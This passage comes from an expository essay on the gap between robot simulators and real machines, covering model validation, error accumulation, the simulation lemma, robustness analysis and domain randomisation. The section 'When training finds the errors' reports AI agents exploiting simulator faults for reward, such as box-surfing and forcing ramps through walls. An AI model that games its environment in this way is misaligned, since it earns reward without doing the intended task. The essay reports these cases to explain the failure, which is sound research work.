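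The changes come to nearly 5,000 lines per flight, which shows that moving from simulator to aircraft took a lot of engineering. But the line count is a poor measure of the reality gap. One wrong line can matter more than a thousand harmless ones, and the count doesn't separate corrections for the simulator's errors from safety rules or new abilities.

The simulated and live dogfights are hard to compare because the live agents had to obey safety rules that the simulated winner had not learned, and their software kept changing. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won in the air. The flights are evidence that agents developed in simulation can, after much revision, fly a real fighter in close combat manoeuvres under supervision, but they provide no evidence that winning in the simulator predicts winning in the air.

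## When may a result found in a model be believed of the world?

DARPA's paired contests showed that skill in a simulator sometimes carries over to a real machine and sometimes doesn't. Reading back is an inference, and writing out its premises shows where it can go wrong:

1. The behaviour occurs in the model.
2. The program computes the model correctly.
3. The model represents, accurately enough, everything in the target that affects the behaviour over the range of conditions in question, except for things that someone has shown not to matter.

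If all three are true, the behaviour will also occur in the target.

Engineers can establish the first premise by running the simulator and the second by verification, for example by checking a braking simulator against the formula d = v²/2a. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that verification can already give a high degree of confidence, and that validating the mathematical model is the main obstacle to reliable prediction.

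The third premise, which we call completeness, is much harder to establish because it covers every cause of the behaviour, including causes nobody has thought of. A simulator's output can look just as convincing when the premise is false. The proof about Stanley's steering was correct but left out the delay. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's simulated drone tracked its position well, but its motion sensor never vibrated. Alice's practice drives also had not revealed the effect of its steering limit in slow, sharp turns.

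Leaving something out of a model is harmless if its effect is small enough, which a short calculation can sometimes show. The braking formula leaves out air resistance. For a 2.5-tonne van with typical drag, air resistance shortens a stop from 30 miles per hour by less than 10 centimetres, and a stop from 70 miles per hour by about 2 metres. The omission is therefore negligible in a city, but could matter on a motorway if the van has to stop at an exact spot. If it only has to stop before a line, the omission is harmless at both speeds, because air resistance only shortens the stop.

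### Why a good match is not a proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that no one can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They had in mind models such as those used to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. They use "verify" to mean showing that a model is true, which is more than engineers usually mean by the word.

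Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who promises to stay at home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the author's mother has died. The promise was sincere, but it left out something that could affect the outcome. They call a system open when this can happen. We can be sure that nothing from outside will interfere only in a closed system, such as a piece of pure mathematics. Models of groundwater are open because nobody knows all the inputs, averaging over a block of rock hides what happens in its pores, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions.

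A match between a model and the data doesn't show that the model is right. If an author plans to stay home and work when it rains, a visitor who finds the author at home working still can't conclude that it is raining, because the author might also work at home on a sunny day. Similarly, a different model might match the data equally well, or two errors in the same model might cancel out.

Suppose a van's brakes take 0.25 seconds to respond and then slow it at 4 metres per second squared. An engineer's model assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, the real van travels 2.5 metres during the delay and 12.5 metres while braking. The model gives 5 metres and 10 metres. Both totals are 15 metres, so a test of stopping distance at this speed shows perfect agreement. From 20 metres per second, however, the van needs 55 metres to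 stop, but the model predicts 50.

A test at a second speed would expose the errors, which is one reason Oreskes and colleagues value varied tests as well as numerous ones. But they warn that modellers often adjust a model until it fits one part of the data and then check it against the rest. When the check goes badly, as it usually does, the modellers adjust the model again, and the remaining data become part of the fitting. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Such predictions typically fail because the modellers have misunderstood the system or because conditions change unexpectedly.

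The logic applies to robots too, but roboticists are usually in a better position to check their models than hydrologists are. They can brake a van 50 times in an afternoon, while hydrologists can't wait thousands of years to see where the waste goes. Roboticists also know most of what is inside the van, although H1ghlander's faulty filter went unnoticed for 12 years. The van's surroundings are as open a system as any aquifer. A warehouse comes closer to a closed system than a street does, because its owner can control the floor, the lighting and who walks in.

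Taken strictly, the argument sets a standard that no evidence about the world could meet, not even evidence from a road test. Oreskes and colleagues accept this and recommend speaking of confirmation, which comes in degrees. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. Part of this dispute is about what "validation" means. An engineer can say that a model matches its target well enough for a stated use without claiming to have proved it true.

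### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat decided that an attack was very unlikely because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, whose echoes the designers had not foreseen. An attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

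*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses this case to explain why proving a program correct does not show that its model fits the world. Programmers write a program in terms of a model, and the proof shows only that the program satisfies a specification written in terms of the same model. If that model includes missiles but no moon, a program can satisfy its specification and still raise the alarm at moonrise.

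A specification can also fail to express what people want. Smith imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification that A × B = C. A user who enters 14 expects 2 and 7, but a program that always answers 1 and C provably satisfies the specification. Ruling out 1 would still allow −1 and −14.

Smith extends the argument to simulation, which he thinks also tests only the relation between program and model. He is right about simulations that a computer calculates entirely. But log replay and hardware-in-the-loop tests include real data or equipment, so they also partly test the relation between model and world. A month of radar recordings from Thule would probably have included a moonrise, even if nobody on the team had thought of the moon.

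*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* concludes that nobody can build an infallible automated decision-maker, because its builders would have to describe every relevant circumstance in advance, and the range of circumstances is unlimited. Many robots can work without such a complete description. A delivery robot can stop when it meets something unfamiliar, and usually the worst result is a late parcel. A missile-warning system has no such safe default if it has to decide within seconds.

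### Doing without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted robots to rely much less on models. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) writes that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. He was writing about what a robot keeps in its memory, not about simulators. His robot Allen treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, weakening with the square of the distance, and added up the pushes to decide which way to move. Without using a map, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurry away.

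The desert races partly support Brooks. Sandstorm hit a boulder because its prepared route kept it from following a road that its sensors had found. But sensors show a robot only what is there now, not what a stopped car will do in the next two seconds or what would happen if the robot turned left instead of right. Talos's lasers had detected Skynet before the two cars collided, and the mistake was to predict that Skynet would stay where it was.

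As advice about testing, Brooks's slogan means testing the real machine in the real world. A test drive includes every detail of the road where it takes place, but not other roads or next week's weather. Anyone who generalises from it assumes that nothing relevant will be different next time, which is another form of the completeness premise.

### Adequate for what?

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, recommends testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. She replies to Oreskes and colleagues that there is usually little point in testing whether a model is true, because its makers know from the start that it isn't. A model is adequate for repeated use if people who use it in a certain way, in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose.

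On this view, a less accurate model can sometimes be the better one. Parker discusses a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta, which had to run fast enough to explore many options within a five-year programme. A slower model might have represented the river more accurately but been less useful.

Parker's view weakens the completeness premise, so that the model needs to represent only enough to give the right answer for the use in question, and the conclusion becomes that the behaviour is very likely, not certain. For example, the van model whose two errors cancel at 10 metres per second always overestimates the stopping distance at lower speeds, but never by more than 63 centimetres. It could be adequate for planning stops in a yard with a speed limit of 10 metres per second, but it would be dangerous on a main road.

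Some evidence about a model's adequacy comes from its construction. Parker gives the example of a climate model that represents the ocean as a simple slab with no internal motion, which clearly can't show how ocean currents will change. Other evidence comes from using the model for its purpose several times and counting the successes. Scientists don't want to wait for a nuclear accident to test a model that predicts the spread of radioactive material, but they can test how well it predicts the spread of another material elsewhere. They then have to judge whether differences between the two cases matter, such as more complex terrain around the reactor, and that judgement is again about completeness.

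Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to the phrase "adequate for a given purpose". They found it in a report on nuclear waste, where the purpose was to comply with federal regulations, and pointed out that the regulations might be inadequate. The warning is fair, but it is a criticism of the purpose rather than of judging models by purpose. The MIT and Cornell teams tuned their cars for DARPA's merging test, which seems to have contributed to their collision in the race. A simulator that perfectly predicted success in the merging test would not have prevented the collision.

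If nobody can show that a model is adequate for an ambitious purpose, Parker suggests considering a less demanding purpose. Climate scientists, for example, may be unable to predict warming to within a set margin but still able to identify what could happen. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes scientists who excluded some climate models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities. Roboticists do something similar when they use a crude simulator to look for possible faults but not to predict how often those faults will occur.

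Judging a model by its purpose is harder when one group makes it and another uses it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises this problem for data in microbiome research. Carmakers have a similar difficulty when they combine models from several suppliers, because a tyre supplier, for example, may not know what decisions its model will be used for.

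### When several models agree

Another approach is to build several models with different flaws and trust the results they share. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, describes the hope behind it: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this approach robustness analysis.

Their standard example is a model of predators and prey:

x′ = αx − βxy

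y′ = −γy + δxy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey multiply at the rate α, and predators die at the rate γ. The other two constants express how much the prey lose and the predators gain when they meet. A poison that kills both species at the rate p lowers α to α − p and raises γ to γ + p. The two populations are in balance when both rates of change are zero, which gives

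x = (γ + p)/δ

y = (α − p)/β

So the poison leaves more prey and fewer predators. If α = 1, γ = 0.5, β = 0.02 and δ = 0.005, there are 100 prey and 50 predators without the poison. With p = 0.1, there are 120 prey and 45 predators.

Ecologists call this the Volterra principle. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, treat it as a striking case of robustness analysis, which theorists use to test whether a result depends on the core of their models or only on the simplifications. The principle still holds, for example, if some prey can hide. It seems to survive so many changes because the equilibrium number of prey depends only on the predators' equation, so a different assumption about how prey multiply would not alter that number.

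The analysis supports a conditional statement. If predators and prey affect each other in this way, and other things are equal, a general poison will favour the prey. But if the poison also kills the plants the prey eat, α falls to zero, the prey die out, and the predators follow. A family of models that leave out the plants would all give the same wrong answer.

Simulators can mislead engineers in the same way. Suppose CTU-CRAS-NORLAB had flown its drone in ten simulators with different tunnels and lasers, but always with a vibration-free motion sensor. Its tracking method would probably have worked in all ten, even though it did not work on the real drone.

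"Independent" is therefore the important word in Levins's slogan. If three simulators each have a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand times. If they share an omission that has a one-in-ten chance of making the result wrong, all three will be wrong at least once in ten times. Levins warned that two models can agree because of a feature nobody intended to put in either.

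Philosophers still disagree about whether agreement among models is evidence at all. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* lists several who deny that it is. One version of the objection, which McLoone, Orzack and Sober put forward in 2025, is that if a model implies a result, that is a truth of logic, and a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. Lehtinen answers in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers are not perfect reasoners and don't know which assumptions a result depends on until they do the calculations. When they find that the result survives without one assumption, they have more reason to attribute it to those that remain. Lehtinen accepts that this support is not empirical by itself and has to be combined with evidence from the world.

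Lehtinen's answer seems right. It also implies that robustness analysis can help only partly with completeness, because modellers can use it to show that an assumption on their list doesn't matter, but not to discover a cause missing from the list. Domain randomisation, in which engineers train a controller in many varied simulators, is related to robustness analysis and has the same limit.

### Robust results and robust controllers

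Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen quote a list of things called "robust" that includes inferences, measurements, models and phenomena. A result is robust if it survives changes to the model. Engineers also use the word in a different sense, for controllers that keep working when the world changes.

Whether a result is robust is a separate question from whether the controller is. Simulators with quite different tyres and roads could all show that the steering rule with a gain of 10 and a delay of 0.2 seconds makes the car weave off its path, as long as they included the delay. That result is robust even though the controller is fragile. Now suppose a van measures how well its brakes are working and starts braking early enough to stop before a line on either tarmac or gravel. Its controller is robust to the change of surface, but a prediction of when it will start braking depends on the surface in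 the simulator.

A robust controller makes the completeness premise easier to satisfy, because fewer features of the world affect the behaviour. Stanley could correct for small errors in its measured position, so a simulator did not need to reproduce them exactly to predict that the car would stay on the road. Engineers can therefore make a simulation more trustworthy by changing the robot instead of the simulator. But a controller tolerates only so much change, and engineers can find the limit in simulation only if they have thought to simulate the relevant kind of change.

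## How do small errors in a simulator become large errors in behaviour?

A walking robot that receives 50 commands a second acts 3,000 times a minute, and each action starts from wherever the last one left it. An error too small to notice in one step can therefore build up, though often it doesn't. Whether it does depends on where the error comes from, how the controller responds to it, and whether engineers also used the simulator to train that controller.

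### Where the errors come from

Most of the reality gap comes from six sources. Contact, motors and the behaviour of other people affect T, the function that describes how the world changes. Sensors and appearance affect O, the function that describes what the robot observes. Software timing affects both, because it determines how old an observation is when the robot acts on it.

Contact is difficult to simulate because forces change abruptly when two things touch. When a physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates motion and contact, finds that two objects overlap, it has to push them apart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that correctly placed a can in a thin-walled basket, after which the can flew out at 22 metres per second. The paper traces such ejections to the distance calculation in PhysX, a widely used engine,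 which treated triangles smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area. Near thin walls, PhysX then calculated an overlap that did not exist, typically 21.5 millimetres deep. Removing that overlap in one simulation step of 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. On five tasks with containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures involved a false contact or similar fault. With a smaller area threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, compared with 89 before.

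Contact can also happen at a different time than the model predicts. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that a legged robot's foot reached the ground late. The controller had already raised the torque to carry the robot's weight, so the joint sped up in the air until the controller reduced the torque. Friction inside the joints causes a different problem. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines it on a legged robot called Saturn Lite. A joint at rest does not move until the motor overcomes its static friction, so a small correction that works in a frictionless simulator may do nothing on the robot.

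Many simulators assume that a motor produces the commanded torque at once. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a real motor's electrical behaviour acts as a low-pass filter, which weakens fast changes more than slow ones. Suppose the torque lags behind the command with a time constant of τ = 0.02 seconds. If the command swings back and forth f times a second, the motor produces only this fraction of the intended swing:

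1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

At 2 swings a second the fraction is 97%, and at 20 it is 37%, so the robot keeps its slow stride but loses most of its quick corrections. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds the motor's inertia, friction and cogging (a tendency to catch at certain angles). The battery's voltage also drops when the motors draw a heavy current, which lowers the maximum torque just when the robot needs it.

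Simulated people usually follow set routes or simple rules for reacting to the robot. If they always step aside, a delivery robot can learn never to give way.

Many simulators also add independent random noise to each sensor reading. If this noise gives a distance sensor a typical error of 2 centimetres, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to 2 millimetres. But Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real errors often depend on the surface, the temperature or the robot's motion, and carry over from one reading to the next. If a shiny floor makes the sensor read 2 centimetres too long every time, averaging 100 readings does not reduce the error.

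Appearance matters most to policies that work from camera images. Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion that comes from recording an image line by line. A policy can come to rely on these clean images and then fail to recognise an object in a real room that it recognised in simulation.

Timing errors can make a vehicle brake late even when each program on board is correct. At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle that reacts a tenth of a second late travels another 1.3 metres before it brakes. In *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles* (2026), Sanghi, an engineer who works on autonomous industrial vehicles, attributes these errors to clocks that drift apart, uneven delays and programs that compete for the same processor. Simulation usually runs with cleaner timing, and log replay preserves only the order of events that occurred on one drive.

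### How errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far such errors can change a robot's score. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn more reward. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. A discount γ, slightly below 1, makes each step count a little less than the one before, so a policy's value is the expected total of

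r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The largest possible value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100.

Now suppose the model and the world differ slightly in T, with a total variation of at most ε in every state. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of next states. For example, if a real robot slips on 2% of its steps and the simulated one on 1%, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.01.

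We run the same policy in both, with the same rewards. Let V(s) be its value in the world from state s, and V̂(s) its value in the model. Each value is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state, s′:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′)

Here P and P̂ are the probabilities of the next state in the world and in the model. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and rearranging, gives

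V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)]V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′)[V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The sum with P̂ − P is the cost of going to the wrong state at this step. The model misplaces at most ε of the probability, and the values of two states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most ε/(1−γ). The other sum is the average difference from the next step onwards. If Δ is the largest difference in value for any state, this sum is at most Δ. Therefore

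Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because one wrong step can lose all the later reward, and every step is another chance to go wrong. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900ε. An error of ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 99, which is almost uninformative for a value that can't exceed 100. Reducing the error to 0.0001 gives a useful bound of 0.99.

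Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound is too pessimistic because it counts some of the misplaced probability more than once. When the rewards are the same in both, their bound is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

For ε = 0.01 this bound gives 49.7 instead of 99, and for ε = 0.0001 it gives 0.98. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays on its feet. In the simulator it never falls, but in the world it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up. Its value is 100 in the simulator and 50.3 in the world, and the difference of 49.7 equals the bound for ε = 0.01. At 50 steps a second, the real robot falls after two seconds on average.

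Testing a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts a robot's motion, one step ahead can reveal little about how well it predicts further ahead. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, removed 30% of the weights from networks that predict how a four-legged robot moves. The smaller networks kept 90% of their skill one step ahead but only 39% two seconds ahead, where skill is measured relative to predicting no change.

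### Why robots often do better than the bound

The lemma allows for the worst error in every state, but a robot visits only some states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the model. Errors elsewhere do not count, as with ice and the warehouse robot.

Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If a simulator always puts a foot one millimetre from where it really lands, the predicted and actual positions never match, so ε is 1, its maximum, even though the robot may walk equally well.

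Feedback can keep such errors small. Suppose Stanley's front wheels point one degree to one side of where its software aims them, and the simulator leaves this out. At 10 metres per second, without correction, the car would drift sideways by about 17 centimetres every second, or 1.7 metres in ten seconds. With a gain of 1 per second, Stanley's steering rule stops the drift once the car is 17 centimetres off its path, and the car stays at that distance.

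Some errors are harder to correct because feedback can itself make a car unstable, as the steering delay showed. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) finds a similar distinction for errors in images. A robot might centre a feature in an ultrasound picture by moving the probe, each time by the amount that would centre the feature in simulation. If the real picture is always shifted by 1 millimetre, the probe ends up about 1 millimetre off. But if the same probe movement shifts the feature twice as far as in simulation, an offset of 10 millimetres to the left becomes 10 millimetres to the right, and the probe swings back and forth without settling. This second error can't be seen in any single image. The study found that neither realistic single images nor success in the simulator was enough to predict success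 on the real robot.

Some errors also cancel each other out, as the wrong delay and wrong deceleration did in the model of a van stopping from 10 metres per second.

A soft robotic fish from ETH Zurich benefited from several of these effects. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained its policy in a simulator that left out the wake and any lasting effect of earlier movements on the water. The simulated motor was also nearly perfect, while the real one had 11 times the rotor inertia and responded about 14 milliseconds late. The policy kept measuring the target's position and correcting the fish's course, and it worked on the real fish without further training. In 22 undisturbed runs, the fish came within 5 centimetres of its target 11 times. The title overstates this result a little, but the result is good evidence that a crude simulator can produce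 a working controller.

### When training finds the errors

The lemma compares one policy in two environments, whereas training searches through many policies. If the bound holds for all of them, Lobel and Parr's argument implies that the policy that does best in the model, when run in the world, falls short of the best policy there by at most twice the bound. With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, that is less than 2 points out of 100. In practice, engineers mostly measure a simulator's error on ordinary behaviour, so the bound may not hold for unusual policies that training finds.

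Suppose a simulator scores 999 of 1,000 gaits correctly, all of them below 90. It gives the remaining gait 95, but that gait would make the real robot fall over immediately and score 0. The average error is less than 0.1 points, and a test of 20 random gaits would miss the fault 98% of the time. A training program that tries all 1,000 gaits and picks the highest score will always choose the bad one.

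*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, several of which exploited faults like this. In one, simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The playing area had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach.

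The same collection includes a policy that learned the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which doesn't work in the real game. This kind of exploitation can also happen on real equipment. In an experiment published in 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to configure a real circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The program instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit relied on those signals, which might have been absent in another room.

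Robot policies do similar things. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that, in early experiments with a walking robot, a policy found a behaviour that earned a high reward in simulation but that the real robot could not reproduce. When the simulated fish's policy could command the motor freely, it chose a fast flutter with small strokes. The simulated thrust depended on the speed of the tail, which is proportional to stroke size times frequency. A stroke of 3 degrees at 10 beats a second therefore pushed as hard as one of 30 degrees at 1 beat a second. Maloney and colleagues had measured the water's effect mainly at slower rates, so they limited the frequency. They expected the flutter to fail in real water but never tried it, so the experiment does not show that the limit was necessary.

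Singh's audit suggests that a simulator can predict ordinary behaviour accurately and still produce policies that fail. The simulators were trained on recordings that contained one trotting gait and no falls. Singh made 18 modified copies of a published learned simulator, and all of them predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of the copies failed to walk, while those trained in the original walked. Singh tested the policies in another simulator, not on a robot, so the results show a failure to transfer between simulators. Transfer to a real machine may be easier or harder.

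### Why more detail doesn't always help

A more detailed simulator can represent more of the world, but each added effect has values that someone must measure or fit, and poor values can make the simulator less accurate. Early versions of the simulated fish swam backwards with some combinations of body mass and water resistance fitted from data. The team fixed this by taking the masses from the design drawings, which left fewer values to fit.

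Detail also takes computing time. Suppose training needs 20 million steps, with 50 steps to each simulated second. A simulator that runs in real time takes 4.6 days, while a simpler one that runs 1,000 times faster takes less than 7 minutes. Engineers can use the time saved to train on many more situations or to correct the simulator and start again. Detailed simulation of water has produced swimming policies that worked on a real robot, but each policy took hours of computing.

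Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that realistic physics can make learning harder. If a humanoid robot doubles in every dimension, its weight grows eightfold. The stiffness its joints need to hold it up grows 16-fold, but its motors' maximum torque grows only about eightfold. Early in training, a policy moves the joints at random. In a large, stiff robot, these movements quickly hit the torque limits, so the policy learns little from them.

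The team first trained a policy for Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the first policy's movements in a detailed simulator, and the second policy worked on the real robot. The paper describes a single case and does not compare this two-stage method with training in the detailed simulator from the start. The result also doesn't show that detail is unnecessary, since the final policy still needed the detailed simulator.

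*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, with more than 10,000 real trials of robot arms doing five tasks, such as stacking bowls. More realistic simulated images improved success on the real robot, but realism beyond a medium setting added little. Realistic physics helped less, even when compared with deliberately extreme values for gravity, friction and bounciness. The policies learned by copying demonstrations, so they had little opportunity to find faults in the physics, which may be why bad physics did so little harm.

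Adding detail to the simulated motors often seems to help more. *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform on which physical robots compete against each other, used about 12.5 minutes of recorded movement to train a neural network that imitated its motors. Policies trained with this network worked on the real machine, while policies trained with idealised motors failed, even when the training varied the simulator at random. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) similarly found that, for a robot boat that collects floating waste, modelling the propulsion better helped more than refining the model of sensor noise. The study warns against applying that ranking to other robots, and recommends testing which errors a policy is most sensitive to.

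A simulator's accuracy matters most in the situations a good policy will meet. Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which learned models that were accurate near high-scoring behaviour led to better control than models trained to be equally accurate everywhere. But engineers do not know in advance which behaviour will score highly, and a faulty simulator can lead them to the wrong one.

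## How can a controller trained in simulation be made to work on a real machine?

Training can produce controllers that exploit a simulator's faults, because the faults are the same in every run. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, proposed making them unreliable. Jakobi worked with artificial evolution, in which a program tests many controllers, keeps those that score well and changes them at random. This was slow on real robots, and in one experiment even simple obstacle avoidance took 65 hours to evolve.

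In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) divides a simulator into two parts. One represents what the behaviour is meant to depend on, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The programmer models this part roughly and varies it a little between trials, so that only controllers that tolerate small errors score well. The other part is whatever else the program needs in order to run, and it may have no basis in reality. The programmer varies this part so much that any controller relying on it fails in some trials. Jakobi calls the result a minimal simulation.

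The simulation has to vary from one trial to the next. In an earlier paper, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated a small wheeled robot, the Khepera. When they added the same extra noise to every trial, some controllers came to rely on it and failed on the real robot, where it was missing.

Jakobi tested the new method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator contained only straight corridors, so at the end of the first, the program moved the robot into the middle of a second, facing its wall. This left a solid wall behind the simulated robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrary and changed them from trial to trial. He also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23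 centimetres.

Evolving the controller in simulation took about four hours on a workstation, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken 17 months. The controller then succeeded in all 60 real trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In another experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square under flickering lamps. Controllers evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable in steady light and failed completely under the lamps. Jakobi's simulator specified only that a pixel showing a wall has a brightness from 0 to 13 and a pixel showing a shape has 14 or 15. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could have any value. Controllers from this crude simulator found the triangle under the lamps.

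Jakobi found that identifying a simulator's arbitrary features was the hardest part of making them unreliable. If there is too much variation, no successful controller can evolve. Today's methods address both problems mainly by measuring more of the machine or by letting the controller adapt.

### Fitting the simulator to the machine

In system identification, engineers send the same commands to the machine and the simulator and record both motions. They then adjust the simulator's values, such as masses and friction, until the two motions match as closely as possible.

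The van with slow brakes shows how this works. It stops in 15 metres from 10 metres per second and in 55 metres from 20. If t is the delay before the brakes respond and a is the deceleration, the two stops give

15 = 10t + 50/a

55 = 20t + 200/a

Doubling the first equation and subtracting it from the second gives 25 = 100/a. So a is 4 metres per second squared and t is 0.25 seconds, which are the true values. Stops from one speed would not have been enough to find both values, so engineers need to choose test motions whose results would differ between the possible explanations.

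Fitting can only find values for effects that the simulator includes. If the simulator left out the delay, fitting would give a deceleration of 3.3 for one stop and 3.6 for the other. The engineer could at least tell from this mismatch that something was missing.

Researchers faced a harder version of this problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Each of its 12 joints contains a motor and a spring, and nobody had an accurate formula for how the motors, springs, delays and control software behaved together. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues simulated the body and legs with ordinary physics. For the joints, they trained a neural network on recordings from the real robot to predict the torque each command would produce. The combined simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and each training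 session took at most 11 hours on a personal computer.

The policy worked on the real robot without further training. In a 30-second test with a new command every two seconds, the robot's speed differed from the commanded speed by an average of 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier controller. The article reports that the earlier controller's error was about 95% higher, but these averages make it about 60% higher. Other policies broke ANYmal's speed record by 25% and got the robot back on its feet after a fall.

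*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes a 2018 experiment on another four-legged robot in which the motor model also mattered. Varying the simulator's physics was not enough for the policy to transfer. The researchers first had to improve the motor model, and then varied only what remained uncertain.

### Training on many simulators at once

Some uncertainty always remains after fitting, and a machine's properties also change as it warms up and wears. Domain randomisation applies Jakobi's idea to this uncertainty. Let ξ be a list of uncertain values, such as friction, mass and delay, and p the distribution from which the program draws them. If J(π; ξ) is the score of policy π in the simulator with those values, training looks for the policy that achieves

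max E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Here E means the average. The program draws a new ξ at the start of each episode, runs the policy, and adjusts it to raise the score. Because a high average can hide failures in some conditions, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends also reporting results for separate groups of conditions.

A controller trained over too narrow a range of values can fail on the real machine, while too wide a range can make it needlessly cautious. The delayed steering rule from Stanley's case shows both problems. A car with gain k and delay τ is stable only if kτ is below π/2. Suppose the real delay is 0.2 seconds. If training covers delays from 0 to 0.05 seconds, a gain of 10 works well in every simulator, but the real car weaves off its path. If training covers delays up to 2 seconds, any gain above 0.79 is unstable somewhere in the range, so training might settle on 0.5. The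 real car is then stable but takes more than five seconds to remove 95% of an error, compared with about one second at a gain of 1.8.

OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, used a program that set the ranges automatically. An ordinary solver chose the moves, and the hand had to carry them out without dropping the cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, first improved the simulated hand, because its fingers moved visibly differently from the real ones. They calibrated the cube only roughly. The program then worked as follows:

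1. It started with a single simulator, set to values measured on the real hand.
2. It moved one value to the edge of its current range and drew the others at random.
3. It ran the policy there until it had enough scores to average.
4. It widened that end of the range if the average was above an upper threshold, and narrowed it if the average was below a lower one.

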